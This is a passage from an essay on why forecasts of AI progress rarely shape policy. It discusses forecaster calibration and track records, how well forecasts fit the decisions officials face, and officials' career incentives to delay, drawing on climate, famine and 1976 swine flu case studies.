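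The first of these forecasters is calibrated, and the second is overconfident. An official should look at calibration as well as the average score, because she decides whether to act by comparing a probability with her threshold. Suppose that the events a forecaster puts at 5% happen 20% of the time. His average Brier score on them is about 0.18, only slightly worse than the 0.16 he would have got by saying 20%. But an official whose threshold is 10% would take no precautions against any of these events. If she knew his calibration, she could read his 5% as 20% and act.

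Calibration isn't enough by itself either. If half of a set of events happen, a forecaster who gives each one a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which are more likely. Another forecaster might give half of the events a 90% chance and the rest a 10% chance, and the events in each group might happen as often as she predicted. She is equally well calibrated, but her average Brier score (lower is better) is 0.09 instead of 0.25.

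An official can judge any of this only if many questions have resolved and the forecaster published every forecast in advance, including those that turned out to be wrong.

### The record on AI so far

No forecast of AGI has resolved, so proper accuracy scores exist only for forecasts on nearer-term questions. The older informal predictions are discouraging. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive, which found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier forecasts that had already failed.

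Some of these scores are bad. The tournament with the Bostrom question brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters as people who either finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of the IARPA tournament or did very well on a later public site. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the organisers published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* On four AI questions, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. For AI reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Scored as a single yes-or-no forecast, 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the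 worst possible.

The forecasters expected too much of green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not uniformly pessimistic about technology. Across all subjects, individual forecasters also did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. This comparison slightly favors the rule, because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel has made the same kind of mistake more recently. In late 2025 the institute asked the panel how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks or months, before the institute had published the forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The institute concluded that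 the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the set contained only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out below the post. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the experts had expected about two in 2026.

People who already expected rapid progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 compare with the results as follows:

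| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
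| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good for predictions made a year ahead. The miss on SWE-bench may not be the forecasters' fault. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and announced in February 2026 that at least 59% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. The forecasts of revenue and public concern, which a finance or labour ministry would care about more, were much worse.

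The same people estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings for its models. Their median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to rank anyone, but the least accurate forecast was on the risk that a biosecurity official would most want to know about.

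Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they compared its figures for 2025 with what happened and put actual progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, whereas leading companies in the scenario reached that level by June. Lifland and Kokotajlo had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and now think the lead is at most two months.

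Lifland and Kokotajlo deserve credit for publishing figures that others can check, but their 65% depends on averaging by category. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They reject those figures because nearly half of the predictions concern compute. Their choice is reasonable, and it gives the less flattering number. A bigger limitation is that a scenario gives one value for each date, without probabilities, so readers cannot calculate a Brier score or check calibration.

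Kokotajlo's record goes back to 2021, when he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year sketch of AI's future. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outsider's assessment, graded 7 of his 9 predictions for 2022 as completely right, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. That is impressive for the period, but the share he got completely right fell as he looked further ahead, and most of the decisions that AI forecasts are supposed to inform need forecasts that reach further than three years.

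### Independence and replication

A forecaster's track record depends on the tests used to score the forecasts, and AI companies have influenced several of those tests. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking but released a substantially different version. Nobody could score the AI Digest survey's fourth question about OpenAI's danger ratings, which covered persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category during the year. A company can therefore affect whether a forecast about it comes true or can be scored at all, though none of these cases proves that the scores are wrong.

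The forecasters are also a small group. Ajeya Cotra, who built the best-known compute model, came third in the AI Digest survey. Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027* and helped to grade it. Epoch AI wrote its analysis of the survey with AI Digest and Lifland's own organisation, the AI Futures Project, and Lifland commented on it. There is nothing improper in this, and few other people know enough to do the work. But if the group shares a mistaken assumption, it could go unnoticed in the forecast, the model and the grading.

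The usual scientific remedy is replication. An independent team would get the code and data, rerun the model, look for errors, and change one assumption at a time to see how far the forecast date moves. Sarma and colleagues report that nobody has done this systematically for the influential AI forecasting models, although critics have examined the main assumptions of Cotra's model. Sarma and colleagues want validation teams in universities, governments, civil society and international partnerships, so that the work continues and stays independent.

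*AI 2027* shows why this would be worth paying for. The forecasters shared a graph of METR's time horizons that contained an error. Progress in 2025 was 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the model behind the scenario predicted. An official who relied on the graph would have concluded that the forecasters had predicted progress much too fast, when on this measure they were almost exactly right.

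Replication can catch a coding error or show that a forecast date depends heavily on one input, but it can't supply the true value of that input. Estimates of the human brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude, so two teams could reproduce Cotra's calculations and still disagree about the date.

### How much better the best forecasters are

The trust view depends partly on the claim that some people are much better at forecasting than the experts officials already consult. The most famous evidence is that forecasters in the Good Judgment Project beat professional intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, by about 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) reviewed the research and found strong evidence that top forecasters beat the general public, but surprisingly little evidence that they beat experts.

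*Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an article from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, re-examines the famous result that the Good Judgment Project's amateur forecasters beat intelligence analysts. The result came from an unpublished study that reported a 35% difference. But the study combined the two groups' forecasts in different ways. It weighted the amateurs by their past accuracy, while the analysts traded in a prediction market, where more confident people have more influence. A like-for-like comparison cut the lead to 10%, which was not statistically significant. According to the project's own account, quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, superforecasters also beat the project's public prediction market by about the same margin as the project beat the analysts' market. Much of the lead was therefore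 probably due to the use of a market rather than to the analysts themselves.

Leech and Yagudin run a research consultancy, and Yagudin also co-leads a group that sells forecasts. They would benefit if forecasters had a large advantage, which makes their finding more believable. Other evidence in their article is mixed. In a project on 217 questions about infectious disease, experienced forecasters were only 3% better than the average expert, and experts with forecasting experience did best. American intelligence was warning of a Russian invasion of Ukraine from early December 2021, while Metaculus users did not put the probability above 50% until mid-February.

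They still think officials should consult forecasters, for a reason that doesn't depend on forecasters being much more accurate than experts. Forecasters' scores show which of them are best, but experts rarely publish scores, so an official who asks an expert will usually get someone of unknown and probably average accuracy. She may do better with the best forecaster than with an average expert, even if the best expert would beat both. The same argument supports scoring the experts, and the disease results suggest that this could produce the best forecasts of all.

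For AI, this reply works well for questions that resolve within a year or two, but much less well for the arrival of AGI. A cybersecurity agency that wants to know how capable models will be next winter could reasonably prefer the people whose forecasts of Cybench scores were closest. But in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views of long-term risks. Epoch AI reports that in the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later.

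The labour official therefore can't choose between a forecast of 2030 and one of 2047 by checking which forecaster has the better record. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030, when her eight-year programme will be half built if she starts it in 2026.

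## The view that forecasts go unused because they do not fit the decision

Suppose the labour official completely trusts a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2047. She still doesn't know whether to start her retraining programme, because that depends on which jobs go first, how many of the people who lose them would enrol, and whether the work they train for would last. She can't work out any of these from the date alone.

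The view that forecasts often go unused because they do not fit the decision draws heavily on research on weather and climate. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. It can match what the forecaster really thinks (consistency), match what happens (quality), or benefit the people who make decisions with it (value). Brier scores measure quality. People who stress trust tend to assume that value will follow once officials can see that quality is high. Dilling and Lemos (2011), in *Creating usable science*, reviewed more than 30 studies of seasonal climate forecasts, some of which found that institutional barriers could leave even a perfectly accurate forecast unused.

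Officials often complain about accuracy. *Weather Forecasts are for Wimps* (Rayner, Lach and Ingram, 2005) draws on more than 120 interviews in American water management. Managers usually blamed poor reliability for their reluctance to use seasonal forecasts, but few could show that they knew how the forecasts had performed, or say consistently how reliable they would have to be. *Feeling at risk matters* (O'Connor and colleagues, 2005), a survey in South Carolina and Pennsylvania, found that managers who thought forecasts reliable were no more likely to use them than managers who didn't. That counts against the trust view, but it isn't direct evidence for the fit view. The best predictor of use was whether managers expected weather problems in the next decade.

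### The usability gap

Lemos, Kirchhoff and Ramprasad (2012), in *Narrowing the climate information usability gap*, call information "useful" if the scientists who produce it expect it to help, and "usable" if people know they can apply it in a decision. The difference between the two is the usability gap, and its size depends on *fit* (how well users think the information meets their needs), *interplay* (how it combines with the knowledge and routines they already have) and *interaction* (how much and how well users and producers talk to each other).

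Suppose a manager at a water utility in Southern California in the late 1990s has to decide how much imported water to buy for the summer. She is invented, but her circumstances come mostly from Rayner and colleagues. Seasonal forecasts then had slightly better than even odds of correctly predicting whether rainfall across several states would be above, near or below average. More than half of her region's water comes from the Colorado River or northern California, and farmers have first claim on most of the state's share of the Colorado. So a forecast of a dry season in the Southwest leaves her unsure how much rain will fall in the places that supply her, and how much of the water she will get. Rayner also observed, in a lecture notice from Flinders University, that forecasts for 30 to 180 days ahead were often too long-range for managers' immediate needs and too short-range for dams, for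 which they wanted decade-long predictions. A calendar of her decisions would show how often the forecasts miss the periods she needs.

Even if she receives a forecast for the right river basins in the right month, poor interplay could still keep her from using it. Agencies on the Potomac and in Southern California plan for the worst drought on record, which in Southern California lasted six years. If her utility already holds enough water to survive a repeat, a forecast of one dry summer would not change her plans. Her colleagues also rely on local experience that can take a newcomer three to ten years to acquire. Lemos and colleagues describe a case in the American Southwest in which researchers had built climate information into models of the water system, but managers still did not use it because they preferred established sources such as environmental impact statements.

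Finally, she has never spoken to a forecaster. She downloads the forecast from a website, and nobody at the forecasting centre knows how she uses it. A conversation could improve the forecast. Dilling and Lemos report that a researcher in the Southeast converted federal forecasts that drought officials couldn't use into a "forecast precipitation index" that they could. A conversation could also change what the manager asks for. In the Southwest, water managers who worked with scientists studying ancient climates began to want information about those climates for drought planning. Our manager might learn from such information that she should prepare for something worse than a six-year drought.

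Dilling and Lemos found this kind of exchange between forecasters and managers in nearly every case of successful use. That pattern may overstate the effect of the exchange, since managers who already want forecasts are the most likely to talk to forecasters. Trials are a better test. Lemos and colleagues also count accuracy and credibility as parts of fit, so evidence that fit in this sense matters doesn't show that relevance matters more than trust.

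### When a better forecast is worth nothing

The cost-loss rule can quantify the manager's problem. Suppose an official can pay 10 for protection against a loss of 100, so her threshold for paying is a 10% chance of harm. She puts the chance at 20% and decides to pay. A new forecast then raises it to 30%. Doing nothing now has a higher expected cost, but she was already going to pay, so the new forecast is worth zero for this decision, however accurate it is.

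The *decision value* of a forecast is the expected cost of the official's best choice without it, minus the expected cost of her best choice with it. Calculating this requires considering every answer the forecasters might give. Suppose they will say either 12% or 28%, and she thinks the two equally likely. Both are above 0.10, so she already knows she will pay. If they could separate the cases more sharply, into 4% and 36%, she would still pay after hearing 36%, but after hearing 4% she would do nothing and expect to lose 4. Her average cost across the two answers would be 7.

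| What the forecasters may report | Her average cost | Decision value |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, as she already believes | 10 | 0 |
| 12% or 28% | 10 | 0 |
| 4% or 36% | 7 | 3 |
| Whether the harm will happen, with certainty | 2 | 8 |

Palmer and Richardson measure a forecast's value on a scale from 0, what a user could achieve with the long-run frequency alone, to 1, what a perfect forecast would allow. If the long-run frequency here is 20%, the sharper forecast scores 3/8, or about 0.38, and the 12-or-28 forecast scores 0.

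Yet that forecast is more accurate than a constant 20%, and someone else might pay for it. An official whose protection costs 20 would buy the protection after hearing 28% but not after hearing 12%, which would cut her average cost from 20 to 16. Real decisions also have more than two options. If the first official could buy stronger protection when the forecast was 30% than when it was 20%, a move between those two forecasts would matter. Doswell and Brooks, in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, thought the relation between accuracy and value was too complex for theory to contribute much, and wanted forecasters to work with users and measure it.

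### Conditional forecasts

Officials mostly want to know what would happen if they did something. A conditional forecast addresses this by giving one probability for the case in which a government adopts a policy and another for the case in which it doesn't. For example, forecasters might put the chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack over three years at 12% with a new safety rule and 20% without it. If the loss is 100, the rule reduces the expected loss from 20 to 12, so it is worth having if it costs less than 8:

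(0.20 − 0.12) × 100 = 8

If the measure costs 10, the official should turn it down, because it prevents only two-fifths of the harm. If she had only the 20% forecast and her threshold of 0.10, she would have adopted it.

A conditional forecast is more relevant than an ordinary one, but much harder to score. If the official adopts the rule, only the 12% forecast can be checked against events, because the 20% forecast assumed there would be no rule. Nobody can then check the eight-point gap on which she based her decision. A forecaster who wants the rule can exploit this by saying 40% instead of 20%. If the exaggeration persuades her to adopt the rule, his 40% forecast will never be scored.

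Honest conditional forecasts can mislead as well. Suppose that the next generation of AI models will be either dangerous or mild, with equal probability. If they are dangerous, the chance of harm is 40% without the rule and 24% with it. If they are mild, it is 10% without and 6% with. The rule cuts the risk by two-fifths in both cases. But governments tend to regulate when they are frightened, so suppose they adopt the rule in 80% of dangerous cases and 20% of mild ones. The chance of harm given that a government adopts the rule is then

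0.8 × 24% + 0.2 × 6% = 20.4%

and the chance given that it doesn't is

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%.

Both figures are correct, but an official who took the difference between them as the effect of the rule would conclude that the rule causes harm. The rule can also look more effective than it is if governments that adopt it also take other precautions. Forecasters could avoid this bias by imagining that a coin toss decides whether the government adopts the rule. But the real decision won't be made that way, which makes the forecasts even harder to score.

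### From AI timelines to policy options

Leicht makes this argument about AI forecasts in *Powerless Predictions*, written the month after *AI 2027* appeared. He argues that too little strategy work connects forecasting to advocacy, and that "almost no-one" effectively works out what the forecasts imply for policy. Dilling and Lemos describe a similar gap in American climate research, where a senior official said in 1992 that turning knowledge into action was not his committee's business.

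Leicht thinks timing matters more in AI than in most policy areas. New models can make a proposal obsolete while people are still drafting it, politicians have few fixed positions, and commercial and geopolitical pressures leave only brief openings after events such as a first major misuse. Advocates need to guess when these openings will come so they can have proposals ready. He cites the campaigns of 2023 and 2024 as evidence of failure, pointing to the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI and the veto of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

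His examples only partly support him. He argues that advocates for SB 1047 should have foreseen that thresholds based on computing power would become less precise, and forecasts of AI progress could have helped with that. But he blames the repeal of the order on party polarisation, and a forecast of AI capabilities contains little about American party politics. He also writes mainly about advocacy groups, and wants each one to bet on one narrow forecast. For example, a group that expects job losses to come before catastrophic misuse would ally with unions and build its policies around displaced workers. If its forecast turned out to be wrong, the group might become nearly irrelevant, but other groups would have made other bets. A country has only one labour ministry, so its officials can't gamble in this way.

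In *Forecasting in Policymaking*, Spokojny (2022) sets out four models for where forecasts could go inside government. He wrote it for fp21, an American group concerned with how the United States makes foreign policy.

| Model | What forecasters do | His main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical | Publish forecasts for officials to consult | Officials may pick those that suit them |
| Early warning | Watch one danger, such as mass killings | Officials have no part in making the forecasts |
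| Policy evaluation | Estimate how likely each policy option is to succeed | Officials may resist, and forecasters may lose objectivity |
| Decision-making | Estimate every factual claim behind a policy | Too expensive and disruptive for now |

Most AI forecasts reach officials through the analytical model, which Spokojny doubts will change many minds. He finds policy evaluation more plausible because officials would have to state a goal that they could fail to reach. But it relies on conditional forecasts, and he notes that nobody has rigorously studied how well these work.

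An official could try one exercise from the decision-making model without reorganising her ministry. She would break a plan into steps and forecast each one. Suppose that half of displaced workers would enrol in the retraining programme, 60% of those would finish, and half of those would find lasting work. The programme would then help 15% of displaced workers. If AI left more jobs open than she feared, and 60% of those who finished found lasting work, it would help 18%. If instead enrolment rose to three-quarters, it would help 22.5%. With these invented numbers, she would do better to study enrolment than to commission another AI forecast.

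Some organisations have tried to get relevant forecasts by running prediction markets or tournaments among their own staff. Michael Story, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, usually advises against this in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*. He thinks forecasters are too quick to blame bureaucracy and ignorance when organisations abandon such projects. A tournament needs clear questions that players consider fair, such as whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a given date, but the organisation's leaders want to know how worried to be about North Korea, or what to do about it. A tournament also usually costs at least six figures, and it won't warn leaders of a danger that nobody has thought of, because someone has to know enough to ask about it.

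Story makes exceptions for subjects on which people have strong reasons to lie, and for finding good forecasters. He says that during the pandemic, the most useful advice from the forecasters he knew came mostly through tweets, private briefings and group chats rather than their official forecasts. This is an insider's recollection, and he had an alternative to promote. He was developing briefings at the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, in which forecasters with good records explain their thinking on one large topic, emphasising conditional questions.

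### The Swift Centre competition

In February 2026 the Swift Centre ran an open competition to turn forecasts into policy advice. It gave participants five forecasts, with detailed reasoning, about events in the next 18 to 24 months. The forecasts covered how autonomously AI systems can act, jobs in British finance and IT, a possible AI market crash, autonomous weapons, and biological threats. Participants chose one and wrote a few pages of advice to a minister. They set out up to three options, with the costs, the risks and how to implement each, then recommended one. They could disagree with the forecast if they explained why.

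The organiser thought that most work on AI safety policy stops too early. By his account, an issue passes through eight stages in government: someone identifies it, others publicise it, officials monitor it, officials escalate it, a minister gives a steer, officials advise, the minister decides, and officials implement the decision. Most AI safety work concentrates on the first two stages. An official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation, so the organiser wanted entrants to supply advice that officials could use almost unchanged.

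Autonomous weapons illustrate the difference. In 2025 Metaculus asked when a G20 country would first field lethal AI weapons that need no human to approve their use. The median answer from 17 forecasters was May 2031, and the middle half of the distribution ran from April 2029 to July 2037. That forecast would not give a British defence minister any options to choose from, whereas one of the competition's notable entries dealt with what British doctrine on such weapons should be. A contest that RAND ran with Metaculus on 21 policy-relevant questions falls between the two, since it gave prizes for accuracy and for comments that identified what could drive the outcome, but not for advice.

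The competition drew 29 entries, which were graded by judges with experience in fields such as energy, national security and AI policy. When the Swift Centre announced the results, it planned to help the best entrants reach decision-makers, but it reported no case of an official using an entry. The competition has therefore shown that people can turn AI forecasts into briefs, but not yet that officials use those briefs. A fairer test would give some officials the briefs and others the forecasts alone. The format also provides little interaction with officials, so participants had to guess what a minister would want to know.

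Government departments may not know what they need from forecasters. The Institute for Government's *Government and academia* (2026) found that British departments had too often been unclear about what they wanted from researchers. All the major departments publish lists of questions on which they want evidence, but the Institute reports that some lists are out of date. Forecasters can't fit their work to a question nobody has settled on, which is probably the best practical argument for talking to officials before making the forecast.

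### Whether a tailored forecast can stay independent

A forecaster who takes his questions from an official may come under pressure to give the answers she wants. Britain had a version of this problem with economic forecasts. OMFIF's *Why restricting the role of forecasters is a bad idea* (2025) describes how the forecasting team inside the Treasury had to balance advising the chancellor with forecasting dispassionately. It judges the independent Office for Budget Responsibility, which took over in 2010, a definite improvement. The law bars the office from examining alternatives to government policy, which keeps it out of some political disputes but also prevents it from making conditional forecasts that compare those alternatives.

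Clients can also ask for too much. Dilling and Lemos warn that users who alone decide what scientists produce may demand information that is scientifically weak or impossible to produce. An official who insists on knowing the month in which AI will replace call-centre workers can probably get an answer, but it is unlikely to be well founded.

Dilling and Lemos nevertheless defend co-production, in which forecasters and users develop the product together. In their view, it differs from working to order because the scientists help set the agenda and can explain what they cannot predict. Intermediaries can also adapt forecasts for users, as the researcher in the Southeast did. Lemos and colleagues add that contact can make forecasts more credible. Water managers in the Pacific Northwest trusted climate models partly because they had followed the models' development. But this work takes money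 and staff, and there are far more potential users than forecasters.

The reply is convincing about the choice of questions but less convincing about the answers. A user's trust in a forecaster is weak evidence that he is independent, since she may trust him because he tends to agree with her. It would be safer for the department to choose the question and the options, let outsiders estimate the probabilities, and publish all of these before deciding. Even then, it would be possible to check only the forecast for the option the department chose.

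## The view that officials have too little reason to act early

The labour official could trust a forecast completely, have it in the form she needs, and still leave the retraining programme to her successor. The programme would cost money this year, but its benefits would arrive around 2034, when she will probably be in another job and nobody will be sure what would have happened without it. If the forecast turns out to be wrong, she could be blamed for requesting the money.

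On this view, officials often understand and believe the warnings they receive but still delay, because they personally stand to lose by acting. Better forecasts would therefore help only a little. For officials to act sooner, they would have to gain more by acting early or lose more by acting late.

### The missing link between famine warnings and relief

This view draws heavily on famine research. Many people blamed the African famines of the mid-1980s on a lack of information, so donors and governments set up more than eight new warning systems in the Sahel and the Horn of Africa between 1985 and 1990. In *The Missing Link*, Buchanan-Smith and Davies (1995) studied how aid agencies and the governments of Ethiopia, Sudan, Chad, Mali and Kenya (in its Turkana district) used the warnings in the drought of 1990–91. They found that most drought famines were no longer hard to predict, but relief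 still came late. Problems with the warnings and with transport caused some of the delay, but the most important causes were institutional and political.

*Food Security* (Buchanan-Smith, Davies and Petty, 1994), an earlier article from the same research, reports that donors tended to wait for malnutrition or deaths, which are signs that early action has already failed. In Chad, food aid arrived 12 months after the recommendation to send it, during a bumper harvest. Officials could also ask for more data as an "escape-hatch" when a decision was difficult. A financial trading house that ignores its own forecasts loses its own money, but the people who go hungry when donors ignore a famine warning have almost no power over those donors.

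Turkana did better. The people making decisions there were close to the drought, had relief options ready, and acted before anyone's health had deteriorated. But Buchanan-Smith and colleagues mention in a note that the system worked less well in 1992, when the political climate was less favourable. This is only one sentence about one district, but it is useful evidence because the system for producing the warnings was the same.

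*Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012) draws on interviews with 30 people who worked for donors, aid agencies and warning systems, and on a workshop for the think tank Chatham House. Donor officials worried more about paying for a crisis that never came than about paying too late. Colleagues could trace a wasteful payment to the person who approved it, while blame for a famine was spread over many donors. "We are asking these guys to put their jobs on the line," someone at an aid agency told Bailey. The agencies had a similar problem. Staff at one of them were slow to raise the alarm about the 2011 drought in the Horn of Africa because they misunderstood the budget rules and thought an emergency response would put them over budget. They felt more responsible for the budget than for the warning.

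Ministers have their own reasons to delay aid. Voters can't see a crisis in its early stages, so a minister may prefer to respond once it is on the evening news. One of Bailey's interviewees recalled that after television coverage of an emergency, a minister's office called to ask for something to spend 10 million on by that afternoon. In a second report, *Managing Famine Risk* (2013), Bailey calls delay "often a politically rational strategy". Foreign policy can add to the reasons for delay, as in Somalia in 2011, when donors were anxious to keep aid away from an armed group.

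Officials can also act sooner when a crisis affects their other political goals. Donors responded slowly to Ethiopia's food crisis in 2000 and much faster in 2003, when the country had become an important partner in the American war on terror. That partnership may explain the faster response, but Ethiopia's war with Eritrea had also frustrated donors in 2000. In southern Africa in 1992–93, donors acted in time partly because they wanted to keep economic reform programmes on track.

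### The official's own threshold

The cost-loss rule compares costs to the public. An official can apply the same rule to costs that fall on her, such as embarrassment, a lost promotion or a hostile committee hearing. Suppose that a needless action costs her 5 and a missed disaster costs her 8. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Disaster on the way | No disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 5 |
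| Wait | 8 | 0 |

If the probability of disaster is *p*, she expects to lose 5 × (1 − *p*) by acting and 8 × *p* by waiting. Acting is better for her when

8*p* > 5(1 − *p*), or *p* > 5/13, about 0.38.

For the public, protection still costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, so its threshold is 10%. When the probability is between 10% and 38%, the public is better off if the official acts, but she is better off waiting. At 30%, she expects to lose 3.5 by acting and 2.4 by waiting. The public expects to lose 10 if she acts and 30 if she waits, so when she waits to protect her career, the public loses 20 more on average.

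Most officials care about the public too. If she gave the public's costs a tenth of the weight of her own, her threshold would fall to 6/23, or 0.26. But if several other donors had also missed the disaster, and sharing the blame reduced her cost to 2, her threshold would rise to 5/7, or 0.71.

This helps explain why officials seem to wait for certainty. Forecasts usually become sharper as a disaster approaches, and the probability may eventually pass 38%, but by then there may be too little time left to act. Accuracy still matters on this view, because this official would act on a forecast that could justify a probability of 50% a year ahead but not on one that could justify only 30%.

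For her threshold to fall to the public's 0.10, her loss from a missed disaster would have to rise to 45, or her loss from a needless action would have to fall below 0.9. The second change is probably easier. Bailey suggests that governments explain to parliament beforehand why early aid is worth the risk, and that managers give staff institutional "cover" for sensible decisions that turn out badly. He also wants charities to praise governments that pay early, which would give officials something to gain.

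Acting early on a drought can cost far less than responding to the emergency. Bailey used estimates from a study for the British aid ministry. In Wajir, Kenya, one emergency response cost $257 million and early action cost $85 million. In southern Ethiopia the figures were $1,614 million and $209 million. If early action removes the need for the emergency response, a donor that cared only about money should act when the probability of an emergency is above 0.33 in Wajir and 0.13 in southern Ethiopia. Counting deaths and lost herds would lower both thresholds.

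### What voters reward

Elected politicians can measure the reward for early action more simply, in votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward spending before or after natural disasters. They sorted federal grants into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. They compared spending in almost every US county over the three years before each presidential election from 1988 to 2004 with the vote for the president's party. Their model accounted for lasting differences between counties and for national swings, so the results depend on how a county's vote changed when its spending changed.

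Spending on disaster relief won votes, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in vote share, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

To estimate what voters were missing, Healy and Malhotra compared preparedness spending over two election cycles with damage in the following cycle. An extra 1% of spending, or $6.7 million, was associated with 0.105% less damage. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so this saved about $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar spent, with a wide 95% range of about $1.60 to $13. The savings continue in later cycles, and Healy and Malhotra put the total at about $15 per dollar, assuming that protection loses 6% of its value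 each year and that money could earn 4% elsewhere. They also note that these savings are an average, and that the next dollar would probably save less if governments had already funded the most urgent projects.

The reason voters behaved this way is less clear. Short memories don't explain it well, because voters responded about as much to relief from earlier in the three years as to relief from the year before the election. They rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not collective relief such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so voters may simply have been rewarding direct payments. If so, a preparedness programme that paid people directly might be more popular, but the data aren't enough to tell.

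Voters may also reward preparedness more when the programme is visible. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for local preparedness. The Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better between 1996 and 2000 in the counties involved than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra could not rule out other differences between the counties. Voters can strongly favour protection after a disaster. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood control after a campaign that cited New Orleans as a warning.

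### The swine flu programme of 1976

Officials who do act early can suffer for it. In early 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with flu, and one left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. Harvey Fineberg, who later helped investigate what followed, told WNYC Studios that the virus was the same type as the one that caused the 1918–19 pandemic. David Sencer, the head of the federal Center for Disease Control, sent his superiors a memo calling for a decision within two weeks. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate almost the entire population.

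The vaccinations began that autumn, and the government suspended them in December after doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyses people and sometimes kills them. By then more than 40 million people had been vaccinated. According to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), the swine flu never reappeared, and public health authorities lost much of their credibility. The next health secretary, Joseph Califano, who commissioned that review, replaced Sencer early in 1977. A new administration may have other reasons to replace people, but an official who watched this happen could easily conclude that it is safer to wait.

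The case also complicates the view that officials have too little reason to act. In 1976 they had a strong reason, because nobody wanted to have ignored a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. If an official stood to lose 95 from a missed pandemic and 5 from a needless programme, she would have had reason to act at any probability of a pandemic above 0.05. Personal incentives can therefore lead officials to overreact as well as delay, depending on which mistake people remember.

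*Reflections*, the book's closing chapter, describes how one scientist, Stallones, summed up the reasoning of the government's vaccine advisers. He considered four cases: a pandemic or none, with a programme or without one. Only a pandemic without a programme did avoidable harm to public health. This is the cost-loss table with the cost of protection set to zero. The threshold is then also zero, so any chance of a pandemic would justify the programme. But the programme did have costs, and most of the experts thought a pandemic was less likely than not.

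Neustadt and Fineberg draw several lessons:

- Officials should have separated the decision to make the vaccine, which was urgent, from the decision to give it to people, which was not. Sencer's memo combined them under one deadline.
- They should have written down their assumptions, including that one dose would be enough and that Congress would stay supportive. Then they could have noticed when an assumption failed.
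- They should have put numbers on the danger. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud of having refused to. Ford heard only that a pandemic was possible, with its probability "unknown", and that remained true however many months passed without one.
- They could have made the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak before using it.

The last suggestion is itself risky. Leading sceptics said they could have planned and carried out the vaccinations within two months of another outbreak, but a dangerous flu could spread a long way in two months. Neustadt and Fineberg also had the advantage of knowing that the flu hadn't come back.

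### Why a heeded warning can look false

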